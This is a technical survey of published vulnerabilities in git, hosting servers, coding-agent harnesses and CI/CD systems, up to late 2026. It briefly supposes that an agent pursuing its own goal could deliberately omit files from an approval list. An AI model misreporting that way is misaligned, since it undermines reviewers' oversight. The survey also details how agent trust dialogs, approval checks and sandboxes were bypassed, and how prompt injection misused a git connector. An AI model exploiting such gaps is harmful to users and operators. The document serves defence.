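Git has also exposed passwords when the program reading a message interpreted it differently from the program that wrote it. To get a stored password, git sends a separate program, called a credential helper, a few lines of text describing the server. In CVE-2020-5260, from April 2020, a hidden line break in an address could add a line to this request. The helper then returned the password for one server, and git sent it to another. The fix made git refuse values containing a line break.

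Within days the project had to fix a related flaw. GitHub's *Git credential helper vulnerability announced (Update)* reports that a malformed address could leave some fields of the request blank, and many helpers took a blank field to mean that any password would do. Almost five years later, another gap came to light. Helpers that use .NET or Node.js, two common software platforms, may treat a carriage return alone as a line break, but git did not. According to TuxCare, a company that maintains older Linux software, this left the 2020 protection incomplete for those helpers until Git 2.48.1 fixed it. Git's developers could not have found the problem by testing git alone, because it depended on how programs maintained by other people read line breaks.

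Attackers can also steal a password without involving a helper. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-32631* describes how cloning a malicious repository with Git for Windows could make the computer send the attacker's server a hash, a scrambled form of the user's password. The attacker could then try to recover the password by guessing, which takes a lot of computation but is possible.

### The six flaws of November 2026

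On 10 November 2026 the Git project fixed six more flaws, which Newren (2026), in *Git security vulnerabilities announced*, described for GitHub.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Consequence | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111760 | The path that git checks is the path it writes | A recursive clone runs the attacker's code | Client |
| CVE-2026-113408 | A server sends a valid branch name for an empty repository | A later update writes outside the folder for branches | Client of a malicious server |
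| CVE-2026-114467 | A message has at most two signatures | Memory corruption or a crash during a merge | Client and hosting server |
| CVE-2026-114469 | A small patch stays small when git unpacks it | A crash | Any machine that applies the patch |
| CVE-2026-105437 | The size of a merged file fits in the number that stores it | Memory corruption | Client and hosting server |
| CVE-2026-114466 | Imported data uses only harmless features | Reading or creating files elsewhere on the disk | Any machine that imports the data |

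In the code-execution flaw, CVE-2026-111760, Git calculated the length of a path correctly but stored it in an integer too small for extremely long paths. *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a path could pass the safety check under one name and be written to disk under a shorter one, which could be .git.

Git already refused to replace a .git folder with a symbolic link. According to The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026), .git is a small file in a newly cloned submodule, so this protection didn't apply. An attacker could therefore replace that file with a link to a folder of malicious hooks. The fixed versions reject overlong paths before their length can change.

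Antipov noted in *Клонируете проект вместе с подмодулями?* (2026) that the project had patched a similar error two years earlier. CERT-FR, the French government's computer security centre, listed all versions of git as affected in *Vulnérabilité dans Git* (2026), but added that the developers believed only recursive clones were at risk.

For a hosting server, the merge flaw CVE-2026-105437 is the most worrying of the six. When someone proposes a change, many servers automatically test whether it would merge cleanly. A setting in .gitattributes affects the size of the merged result. The Hacker News explains that if the server reads that file from the repository, any user who can push a branch and open a merge request can trigger the flaw. A coding agent normally has both permissions. According to OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Git, допускающая выполнение кода при клонировании из вредоносного Git-репозитория*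 (2026), an attacker could use the flaw to run code in GitLab's configuration, and GitLab 19.5.4 blocked this. Administrators who could not upgrade at once could lock the setting to a safe value or turn off the merge test for untrusted repositories.

In 2019, the git project restricted what imported data could do, in response to CVE-2019-1348. According to OpenNET, the import flaw, CVE-2026-114466, involved some newer import features that never came under those restrictions. Git now rejects these features in imported data unless the calling program explicitly allows unsafe features. The original restriction was sound, but developers had to remember to apply it to each new feature.

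### Flaws in hosting servers

A hosting server surrounds git with a much larger program that handles accounts, web pages, merge requests and search. In 2025 and 2026, the most serious server flaws were mainly in this surrounding program.

CVE-2026-3854 affected both GitHub Enterprise Server and GitHub's public service. A user can attach short text values, called push options, to a push. GitHub copied these into messages between its internal services without sufficient checks, so a value could break a message's format and add fields of the user's choosing. Anyone with an account could run commands on GitHub's servers with a single push from an ordinary git client, according to *Securing GitHub* by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw. On a company's own server, an attacker could have reached every repository and the internal secrets, according to heise online's *GitHub and GitHub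 Enterprise Server*.

Wiz reported the flaw on 4 March 2026. GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline* says that the company confirmed it and fixed the public service in less than two hours, and that its investigation found no exploitation. Wiz used AI to help find the flaw in programs whose source code GitHub doesn't publish, so keeping the source secret gives less protection than it used to.

GitLab's worst flaws of 2026 were in the regular expression engine that comes with the Ruby programming language, which GitLab uses to search text for patterns and which has little to do with git. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports that an integer overflow in this engine, CVE-2026-110264, could let someone run code on the server without logging in. The flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and affected every version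 of GitLab since 7.0, from 2014.

The same researcher had reported three other flaws in the engine within a month. GitLab had fixed one of them, also rated 10.0, nine days earlier, and administrators who had promptly installed that update had to update again. GitLab hasn't disclosed the conditions under which an attacker could reach the engine, so an operator can't tell whether an agent's files or requests could have met them. GitLab saw no sign of attacks, and CISA had not listed the flaw by 22 October.

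Attackers exploited CVE-2026-60004 in Gitea, a smaller hosting server that organisations install themselves. Gitea can apply a patch, a file describing changes, to a repository. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, explains that a malicious patch could plant a hook, which then ran under the server's account. The attacker needed only write access to a repository, and by default anyone could register on a Gitea server and create one. One documented attack installed what looked like cryptocurrency-mining software.

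The Gitea flaw scored 9.8, according to Security NEXT's *米当局、「Gitea」のRCE脆弱性に注意喚起* (2026), and version 1.27.1 fixed it on 27 July 2026. On 25 August, CISA listed it as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to act. Turning off open registration stops strangers from creating accounts, but an agent that already has an account and may push to a repository could still exploit the flaw.

Gitea began as an offshoot of Gogs, which has had similar vulnerabilities. In 2025 attackers exploited CVE-2025-8110 in Gogs before a fix existed. Gogs had restricted the paths that users could edit through its API, but didn't check whether a file at a permitted path was a symbolic link leading out of the repository. In 2026 the security company Rapid7 found that Gogs passed branch names to git in a way that let a name act as an option, the same error that git had fixed in 2017 and 2018. A logged-in user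 could run code on the server by giving a branch a malicious name and asking Gogs to merge it in a particular way.

周 (2026) reports in *Gogs修補重大零時差漏洞* that Rapid7 received no reply from the Gogs developers and published details of the flaw in late May. The developers released a fix on 7 June, using code Rapid7 had supplied. The flaw scored 9.4 but still had no CVE number at that point, so CISA's catalogue could not include it.

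### Why the same errors return

The most persistent cause is that two pieces of code interpret the same data differently. Git and a Windows file system treated capital letters differently. Git's own writer and reader handled a carriage return differently, and so did git and some of its credential helpers. In each case the data passed a check under one interpretation, and the program acted on another. Rejecting unusual input altogether, such as an extremely long path, helps more than forbidding one more name, which doesn't remove the cause. Acting on exactly the value that passed the check also helps more.

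A second program that reads git's formats may interpret them differently from git, even if it is written in a safer language. Rewriting git in Rust would prevent most memory errors, including the kind behind the merge flaw, but programmers would still have to guard against other flaws, such as the submodule error in gitoxide, which is written in Rust.

These disagreements are dangerous mainly because hooks and certain settings in .git can make git run a program, so a small error about paths can lead to code execution rather than just damage to the project's history. Git's developers have tried to keep such instructions out of the files that come with a clone. In 2019, for example, they stopped .gitmodules from supplying a command to run when a user updates a submodule. gitoxide had a similar flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6SNS6KMP*, an entry in the AI company's public list of flaws found by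 its models, shows the repaired code rejecting commands from .gitmodules.

Many of the published vulnerabilities also come from features added for convenience. Submodules save people from copying other projects by hand, partial downloads offered by the server make clones faster, and automatic merge tests save reviewers time. Each of these features made git or the server process more data from strangers without anyone asking. Several are optional, and an operator can turn them off for agents. Attackers then couldn't exploit flaws in merging or submodule paths on that machine, including undiscovered ones.

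### When the agent reads and when it writes

If an agent only reads other people's repositories, the client flaws matter most: misread names, submodule paths, values that become options, and faulty responses from a malicious server. After the November fixes, GitHub advised users to clone only from trusted servers and not to clone untrusted repositories recursively. An agent used to examine unfamiliar code can't easily follow that advice. A successful attacker controls the machine where git runs. If that machine is the sandbox, the boundary still holds, though the attacker can use any password or key inside it. If the harness clones the repository on the host computer before the agent starts, the attack begins outside the sandbox.

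Server flaws become important once the agent has write access. A coding agent routinely pushes branches, names them, proposes merges and submits patches, and each of these actions exposed a serious flaw in at least one hosting server in 2026.

Flaws in the git client still matter when the agent writes to a repository, because a reviewer may clone its branch or a CI/CD runner may fetch the branch and its submodules. CVE-2025-48384 could in principle let code from the agent's repository run on either machine, even though GitHub's servers were not affected. A host can inspect incoming repositories and block the malformed ones it recognises, but its checks cover only flaws that somebody has already reported.

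The agent's working folder contains any hooks and settings the agent left there, and the ownership check doesn't help if the agent ran under the operator's own account. An operator can avoid this by fetching the agent's work as a fresh clone on an up-to-date machine that holds no valuable credentials, and by never running git in the agent's folder.

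## How coding agents call git, and where that has failed

Even if an operator never runs git in an agent's folder, the harness usually does. As soon as a coding agent opens a folder, it runs git to find out which branch it is on and which files have changed. The harness includes this information in the text it gives the model. Because the model didn't request these calls, the harness doesn't treat them as tool calls. In several agents, they ran outside the sandbox, with the user's full privileges and without an approval prompt.

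### When each check happens

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a typical set of checks. When someone starts it in an unfamiliar folder, it prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder. Connectors that a project defines have a separate approval prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. During the session, the harness checks each shell command the model proposes against the user's rules. In manual mode, it prompts the user about any command it can't fully analyse, even if a rule allows part of it. Sandboxed commands can run without this prompt.

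| Moment | What can run | Check that should come first |
|---|---|---|
| The harness opens a folder | The harness's own git calls, and any program git starts | The trust dialog, but some agents called git before it |
| The user trusts the folder | Connectors and other programs that the project's settings name | The trust dialog, sometimes with a separate approval |
| The model proposes a command | The command, and whatever files it reads | The user's rules or an approval prompt |
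| The agent installs a plugin | The plugin's code | A comparison with the version that someone reviewed |

Each of these checks failed in at least one widely used agent in 2026.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) traces them to a performance setting in git. The setting names a program that helps git find changed files, and git runs it during routine status checks. Git reads the setting from the project's own configuration, so whoever prepared the folder can choose the program. When the harness used git to list changed files, git ran the attacker's program.

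In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke. In goose, an open-source agent, the review command started the program before goose had contacted a model.

An ordinary clone does not copy the source repository's .git/config, so cloning a hostile project does not expose the user to this attack, and neither does fetching or pulling from a hostile server. The project has to arrive as files with its .git folder intact, for example in an archive, on a shared drive, through a synchronised folder or on a USB stick. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that all of Manifold's demonstrations used zip archives. The need for an intact .git folder makes GitSpawn narrower than the git flaws that a recursive clone could trigger, but an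 archive from a client or colleague is the sort of thing people ask an agent to examine. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) found no reports of exploitation by 9 September.

A clone protects the user from the project's author, but not from an agent that later changes .git. The harness should therefore run git inside the sandbox, or in a way that ignores the project's settings.

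The makers responded very differently, as paddo's account shows:

| Agent | Maker's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Published three CVEs | Fixed, from version 0.131.0 of the command-line program |
| goose | Acknowledged the report and published CVE-2026-72718 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed, with no advisory that paddo could find |
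| Claude Code | Closed both reports as duplicates | One flaw fixed by 2.1.196, the other still open in 2.1.252 |
| Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Still open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had labelled "informative" | Still open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Did not assess the report after six contacts | Still open in 0.21.0 |

Five of Manifold's reports were marked as duplicates, so other people had found the same flaws independently. An attacker could presumably have found them too.

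### OpenAI's three CVEs

The three CVEs that OpenAI published on the same day each cover a different setting. The first, CVE-2026-19592, concerns the same performance setting as GitSpawn and affected both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), Codex collected information about the repository without disabling the setting. The attacker's program could read, change or delete the user's files.

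The other two affected only the desktop version. In CVE-2026-19590, described in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), Codex accepted the project's setting for where git looks for hooks. In CVE-2026-19593, opening a folder was enough to make git run a filter, a program that converts files as git reads them. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593* adds that this required no trust prompt, approval or interaction with a model. An entrant in the hacking contest Pwn2Own found this flaw, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) gives 2 June as the date it was reported to OpenAI.

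OpenAI fixed all three by updating Codex. The first two have a severity score of 7.3, again calculated on the assumption that a user has to open the folder.

### Why the flaw came back in Claude Code

Claude Code had the same flaw a year earlier. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* (Nizry) describes how researchers at Sonar examined everything Claude Code did before its trust dialog appeared. They found that it ran git's status check, which in turn ran any program that the project's configuration named for that purpose.

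Version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, no longer ran the status check before the dialog. But Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands before it. Several settings that looked dangerous had no effect on these commands, but one command could verify the signatures on past changes using a program chosen by the project's configuration. A separate flaw let the project's Claude Code settings start programs before the dialog. Anthropic had fixed all of this by version 2.0.71, in December.

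In June 2026 Manifold found that, at startup, version 2.1.193 was again running the program named by the original setting. Anthropic fixed that within three version numbers. In July Manifold reported a second path, through a command that sends code to a paid review service. This was the flaw still open in September, and Manifold has not said which setting the flaw involves.

paddo attributes the recurrence to the type of fix. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, had the same flaw in 2021, and Microsoft stopped the editor from running git at all until the user trusted the folder. Claude Code instead switched off dangerous settings in individual git calls. Every new feature that calls git then needs the same precaution, and Anthropic added the review command after Sonar's findings. The approach also requires a complete list of dangerous settings, a weakness it shares with the incomplete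 guard in simple-git. Waiting for the dialog needs no such list, although it does nothing for a user who goes on to trust a malicious folder.

When paddo tested version 2.1.259 in non-interactive mode, the original setting no longer had any effect. But paddo found no mention of git or the trust dialog in the release notes for the fixed versions, so an operator who relied on those notes would not have known that a particular update mattered.

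Users have few good ways to protect themselves by changing git's settings. Heaton recommends turning the performance setting off in the user's personal configuration, but Sonar points out that a project's settings override the user's, so a malicious project can turn it back on. In 2022 git introduced a protection that deals with repositories hidden among a project's ordinary files, but when grith, a company that sells security software for agents, tried it against a prepared configuration, the attacker's program still ran. Blanking the setting in the git call itself stopped the program, but only the maker of the harness can do that for every call.

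Git's developers could also be considered responsible, since git runs a program just because a folder's configuration names one. *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* (Steven, 2022) described this risk long before the coding agents appeared. Steven at first blamed tools that run git on untrusted repositories, and had a strong sense that git's security team agreed. That view is consistent with git's stated threat model, which treats the files in .git as trusted. It also means an agent's maker can't expect a git update to solve the problem.

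### Anthropic's git connector

An operator can give an agent a connector for git instead of a shell. Anthropic publishes a reference version, mcp-server-git, to show developers how to do this safely. In January 2026 the start-up Cyata reported several vulnerabilities in it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026), they could let an attacker access arbitrary files and, in some circumstances, run code. They affected all default installations of versions released before 18 December 2025.

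Unlike GitSpawn, this attack went through the model. The attacker used prompt injection to make the agent call the connector in a harmful way, which turned the connector into a confused deputy. Besides offering only a short list of operations, the connector must therefore restrict the values that the agent supplies for each one, such as which folder to work in. Because developers base their own connectors on a reference version, its mistakes may remain in software that Anthropic can't update.

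### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin's owner from replacing reviewed code with something malicious, a marketplace can pin the plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one version. In September 2026 the company Air Security reported that four of the most widely used agents did not enforce the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version from git but never checked which version they received.

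Git can interpret some names in more than one way. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this to make an agent install different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Google's Gemini CLI instead fetched the right version, but a later step could substitute another. Neither attack required the user to do anything.

The fix is a single check after installation that stops the process if the version in the folder isn't the pinned one. Anthropic added it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. By 21 September Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Existing users of Gemini CLI remain exposed for as long as they keep using it.

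The marketplace's list of permitted code had the correct hash, but nothing enforced the list. A reviewer who checked only the configuration would therefore have missed this flaw.

### When the approved command is not what runs

A check can also fail when it interprets a command differently from the program that runs it. Codex runs commands it classifies as safe without asking the user. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), a fourth CVE that OpenAI published on 1 September, Codex interpreted some syntax in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, differently from PowerShell itself. Codex could therefore mistake a git command that writes files for a safe one.

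For an attack to work, Codex had to follow instructions in a malicious repository. The command could then change Codex's own configuration, which might let the attacker's code run later. The sandbox still applied, and on macOS and Linux its default settings could prevent the write. This second layer could protect against Codex's error in classifying the command, because the sandbox restricts what a command does regardless of how Codex classified it.

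Claude Code's trust check had a similar error. To decide whether the user already trusted a folder, it relied on a file that git uses to connect an extra working folder to its main repository, but it did not validate that file. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* explains that a malicious project could supply the file and pass for a project the user had already trusted, so Claude Code skipped the trust dialog. The user only had to clone the project and start Claude Code in it, but the attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

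Even if the harness interprets a command correctly, the command may read files that nobody approved. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a workflow file that deploys a company's cloud services. A reviewer approves the file, and the system stores its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. But the permissions the deployment grants are in other files. If someone edits one of those after approval, the workflow's digest still matches, and the deployment goes ahead with permissions the reviewer never saw.

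Hossen defines a run's authority set as all the repository files the run is configured to read. This set, written A(R, t), depends on the repository's state R and the task t. An approval is sound if it covers every file in A(R, t), and exact if it covers no others. Approving a single file is therefore sound only if the run is configured to read no other files.

To find out how often this matters, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (about 55%) left the approved file unchanged. These were ordinary changes by developers, not attacks. One repository accounted for 130 of them, and without it the share falls to about 44%. Hossen chose the repositories because their workflows depended on other files, so the percentage doesn't apply to software projects in general. Still, a check on one file can miss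 a large share of the relevant changes.

Hossen then demonstrated the consequences on copies of two of the repositories. In one, an edit gave a deployed service permission to write to a storage area it could previously only read. In the other, changing one line reduced the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, while a check on the whole authority set rejected them.

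The simplest remedy is to approve an exact commit, which covers every file, and run only that commit. But a user who lets an agent run a command without asking again wants the approval to last as the project changes. For these standing approvals, Hossen proposes storing a digest of the authority set. In the 20 repositories, this would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

Someone still has to list the files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do it, with models from the first half of 2026, and kept 62 of the resulting records. The agents calculated 61 of the digests correctly, and 59 records covered all the necessary files. But two records for a deployment with 42 configuration files included none of them, and they looked as valid as the rest. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of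 its inputs. Newer models would probably omit fewer files by mistake, but the recommendation would still apply because an agent pursuing its own goal could leave files out deliberately.

A user may read an approval dialog carefully and still approve something other than what it describes. Hossen cites Weng's observation that the agent itself writes the dialog's description, and Weng's proposal that a separate program should display the real action and tie the approval to it. Hossen also cites security companies' reports of dialogs that showed one file's path while a symbolic link redirected the write to another file.

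Some users give broad approval in advance. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,660 public agent setups and found that 15.4% either did not specify the version of a connector or gave broad advance permission to run commands. Their sample favoured projects that advertise their use of agents, and they did not measure whether anyone was harmed. They also had to correct 62 findings because their scanner had interpreted one type of permission more broadly than Claude Code does, which shows that even specialists in checking these rules can misread them.

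### Reports that makers rejected

Some makers consider part of this behaviour intentional. Adversa AI, a security company, showed that a project's settings could start programs in four coding agents as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, because it treats accepting the dialog as consent to the project's full configuration.

This is a reasonable position when a developer is at the keyboard, because someone who trusts a project will often build and run it soon after, which gives its author just as much power. But consent requires the user to know what they are agreeing to. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the dialog defaults to "yes" in most cases. An earlier advisory, reproduced in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient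 Startup Warning*, treated Claude Code's dialog as a vulnerability because it did not properly explain that, once the user accepted, the program could execute files in the folder without further confirmation.

Makers can also ask for consent in smaller steps, but this helps only if the separate approvals cover every way that a project can start a program. Codex requires a separate review before it runs programs that a project attaches to events in the agent's session. Datadog Security Labs still got a trusted project to run its own code in Codex through a connector's configuration. It did the same in Claude Code by making the automatic git calls start a program from the repository instead of git.

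The consent argument doesn't apply to GitSpawn in Claude Code or Hermes Agent, where the attacker's program ran before the user had answered. xAI labeled the Grok Build flaw "informative", which usually means no fix is necessary. That label is also hard to defend, because a cautious user may open a folder to decide whether to trust it, and the attacker's program had already run by the first keystroke.

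Claude Code shows its trust dialog only in interactive sessions, so nobody is asked for consent when the agent runs unattended. One of Adversa's demonstrations ran in a CI/CD pipeline, where nobody had to click anything. An operator who runs an agent this way has in effect trusted every folder it will open, including folders whose contents an outsider can change. A safety case for an unattended agent therefore can't count the dialog as a safeguard.

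## Published vulnerabilities in CI/CD systems

After an agent pushes a branch, the next program to handle its work is usually a CI/CD system. Unlike a git server, which shouldn't run code from a repository, a CI/CD system exists to run that code and may do so hundreds of times a day. Its operator therefore has to secure it by controlling where the code runs and what it can reach, rather than by blocking the code.

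An intruder who breaks into a CI/CD system can reach a great deal, because the system also holds the credentials for publishing the software it builds. Jenkins, an open-source CI/CD server, typically stores secrets that give access to source code, user directories, cloud providers and the machines that receive finished software. An intruder in TeamCity, a commercial CI/CD server, could take a company's source code and the certificates with which it signs its programs, and could alter how it builds and releases them, according to *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Exploiting JetBrains TeamCity CVE Globally*, an advisory from CISA and other American, Polish and British agencies. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, used access of this sort in 2020 to compromise the software company SolarWinds and its customers.

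A CI/CD system's server schedules jobs for the runners and stores the credentials. The server's maker is responsible for fixing errors in its code, but updating the server doesn't remove errors in a workflow, because those are in a file that the customer wrote.

### Ways around the login

In September 2023, JetBrains fixed CVE-2023-42793 in its TeamCity server. The server required a login on the usual route to its functions but not on another. According to JetBrains' *Critical Security Issue Affecting TeamCity On-Premises* (2023), anyone who could reach the server over the web could run code on it and take administrative control. The flaw affected every self-hosted version before 2023.05.4. JetBrains had already updated the servers it ran for customers.

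The SVR began exploiting the flaw later that month on servers that were still unpatched. CISA and its partners reported that the SVR installed backdoors and moved on to other machines in the victims' networks, but had apparently not tampered with the software the victims were building. They advised organizations that had not patched right away to assume that an intruder had got in.

Less than six months later, TeamCity had another flaw in the same category, CVE-2024-27198, which again let someone without an account take administrative control. Version 2023.11.4 fixed it and a related flaw, CVE-2024-27199, on 4 March 2024, according to JetBrains' *Additional Critical Security Issues Affecting TeamCity On-Premises* (2024). Rapid7, which had found both flaws, published full details five hours after the fix. JetBrains' *Preventing Exploits* (2024) collects reports from customers. One woke to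 the security notice the next morning and found several unknown accounts on the server. Another interrupted a ransomware attack only after it had encrypted all the finished builds. By 6 March, a project that scans the web had found signs of rogue accounts on 1,400 servers, according to SecurityWeek.

JetBrains blamed the attacks on Rapid7's early publication. Rapid7 had worried that JetBrains would fix the flaws without telling anyone how serious they were. Either way, companies that installed updates once a week were too slow to patch before the attacks began.

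CISA did not add CVE-2024-27199 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities until April 2026, although the security writer Colten Anderson (2026) says that a ransomware group had used it within days of the fix. For two years, an operator who relied on the catalogue would have ranked it below listed flaws that were no more dangerous.

On 27 July 2026, JetBrains disclosed CVE-2026-63077, another flaw that attackers could exploit without logging in. It was in the protocol that runners use to ask the server for work. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63077* (2026) classifies the error as deserialization of untrusted data, meaning the server rebuilt objects from a message without adequately restricting which objects the message could create. An attacker could run operating-system commands with the server's privileges. The flaw scored 9.8 and affected all self-hosted versions before the fixes in 2025.11.7 and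 2026.1.3. JetBrains knew of no attacks when it published the advisory, but CISA listed the flaw as exploited about a week later, according to SecurityWeek.

JetBrains' *CVE-2026-63077* (2026) confirms the attacks and recommends that, as longer-term precautions, customers let only trusted networks reach the server, give it as few operating-system privileges as possible, and keep it on a different machine from the runners. Restricting network access keeps out most strangers but protects less against an agent, because the agent's code runs on a runner, and runners have to reach the server to get their jobs.

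GitLab combines a git server with a CI/CD system, so a stolen GitLab account can give access to both. In May 2023 its developers began letting users reset a password through a second email address. Because of a bug in the verification, the server could send the reset message to an address the account's owner had never confirmed. This flaw, CVE-2023-7028, let an attacker take over an account without the owner doing anything, and GitLab (2024) gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0.

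GitLab fixed the flaw in January 2024 and stopped accepting several addresses in one reset request. Two-factor login also protected users, since an attacker could reset the password but not log in. GitLab found no abuse on the services it runs itself. CISA later listed the flaw as exploited, and GCVE gives 22 May 2024 as the deadline for federal agencies to act.

### Unsafe handling of files

Jenkins accepts commands from scripts as well as through its web pages. The library that interpreted these commands had a feature that replaced a file's name with the file's contents. Jenkins hadn't turned this feature off, so a person sending a command could read files on the server (CVE-2024-23897; Jenkins, 2024). Reading a whole file required permission to view the server, but someone without that permission could still read the first few lines.

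Some of those files held the keys Jenkins uses to protect stored credentials and login cookies. An attacker with the keys might decrypt the credentials, or pose as an administrator and run code. Whether this worked depended partly on how the server encoded text. More than 90% of the servers reporting statistics used an encoding that lost about half of each key when the file was read, which was too much to guess. Many Windows servers used an encoding that lost far less.

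Until then, the Jenkins developers had scored flaws of this type as threats to confidentiality only. They now assume that an attacker who can read any file can probably also change data and interrupt the service. The same assumption is sensible for any intermediary that keeps its credentials on disk.

Jenkins fixed the flaw in January 2024 by turning the feature off in version 2.442 and the corresponding long-term releases. Two Jenkins plugins that used the same library had the same flaw, and one had no fix when the advisory came out. In late July, attackers used the flaw in a ransomware attack on Brontoo Technology Solutions, which disrupted banks in India. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA listed the flaw as exploited the following month, when more than 31,000 servers still appeared vulnerable, down from almost 50,000 in January.

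GitLab's CVE-2021-22205 was in the handling of image uploads, a feature even further removed from building software. GitLab passed uploaded images to ExifTool, a separate program that removes metadata from photographs, without properly checking the files first. A malicious image could make the server run commands. *GitLab Critical Security Release* (Couture, 2021) announced the fix in versions 13.10.3, 13.9.6 and 13.8.8 on 14 April 2021. The initial severity score was 9.9, on the assumption that an attacker needed an ordinary account.

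Attackers turned out not to need an account to exploit the flaw, and GitLab raised its severity score to 10.0 that September. In November, at least half of the 60,000 GitLab servers on the internet still lacked the fix, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in GitLab* (2021). The Record's *GitLab servers are being exploited in DDoS attacks* describes how attackers took over unpatched servers and used them to flood other sites with traffic, sometimes at more than a terabit per second. For a company whose users all had accounts, the flaw was just as serious in April as in September, and an operator of agents is in the same position.

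Attackers also exploit old flaws. In February 2026, CISA (2026) added CVE-2021-39935, a GitLab flaw with a 2021 identifier, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw allows server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send network requests on the attacker's behalf. The server thus becomes a confused deputy, often with much wider network access than a sandbox has.

### Workflows that run outsiders' text or code

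A CI/CD server with no flaws will still run a badly written workflow. Most workflow mistakes never get a CVE number, because each one is in a single project's own files.

One common mistake is script injection. Workflows often use details of a pull request, which is GitHub's name for a proposal to merge a branch. A workflow might print the title, for example. GitHub Actions can insert the title into a shell script before the shell reads it. The shell then cannot distinguish the title from the rest of the script, so whoever wrote the title can add commands. Git had a similar flaw when it passed on server names that ssh interpreted as options. The remedy is to pass the title to the script in a variable, which a correctly written script treats as data.

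Shared components can also allow command injection. The component tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request changes. Before version 41, a file's name could become part of a command in a workflow that used this list (CVE-2023-51664). If a workflow includes an AI agent, text from a pull request can also reach the model as a prompt injection.

The other common mistake is running a stranger's code with the project's credentials. A project can't test a contribution without running it, so GitHub's usual trigger for pull requests from a fork (a contributor's own copy of the repository) withholds the project's stored secrets and normally supplies a read-only token. Some tasks, such as labelling the pull request, need more access. For these, GitHub has a second trigger that runs the project's own version of the workflow and can give it secrets and a token with write access. This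 is reasonable as long as the workflow treats the contribution only as data. But if the workflow fetches and builds the contributor's code, that code can use any secrets and write access the workflow has.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, calls the wider class of attack "poisoned pipeline execution". An attacker who can change files in a repository, but has no access to the CI/CD server, uses those files to make the pipeline run their commands. In the direct form, the attacker edits the workflow file. In the indirect form, they edit something the workflow runs, such as a build script or a test. A project can require a particular person to approve any change to the workflow file, but it can't lock everything the workflow runs, because that includes the program under development.

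The server's settings can let more people run pipelines on it. A Jenkins plugin that looked for projects in a GitLab group also included any project shared with the group. This flaw, CVE-2024-23901, let an attacker share a project with the group and have Jenkins build the attacker's pipeline at the next scan. The plugin now ignores shared projects unless an administrator chooses to include them. The developers rated the flaw medium severity, though the harm would depend on what the jobs on that server could access.

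### The tj-actions compromise

Most workflows also run code from people outside the project. In March 2025 attackers took over the GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files and made it write the secrets of workflows that used it to those workflows' logs. The change was recorded as CVE-2025-30066, although it was deliberate and not a programming error.

A tag is a readable name for a version, such as v45, and whoever controls a repository can move it to different code. The attackers moved existing tags to their malicious commit, according to the advisory text published by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer security centre. A workflow that had requested the same tag for months received the malicious code on its next run, without anyone choosing to install a new version. Workflows pinned to the hash of an earlier commit kept running that commit.

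StepSecurity, a company that monitors pipelines, noticed the attack on 14 March when its tool recorded a connection to an unexpected address. It estimated that the attack began at about 16:00 UTC, and seven hours later most versions were compromised. The next day it found public repositories with secrets in their logs, where anyone could copy them. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying it found no evidence that the malicious code had sent the secrets anywhere else.

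CISA (2025) told organisations to look for uses of tj-actions/changed-files between 12 March and noon UTC on 15 March, a longer period than StepSecurity gave. It also warned about components from another publisher, reviewdog, that were compromised for under two hours on 11 March. It listed both compromises as exploited. Version 46.0.1 of tj-actions/changed-files was clean, but even after updating, owners had to replace any leaked secrets except tokens that had expired with the job.

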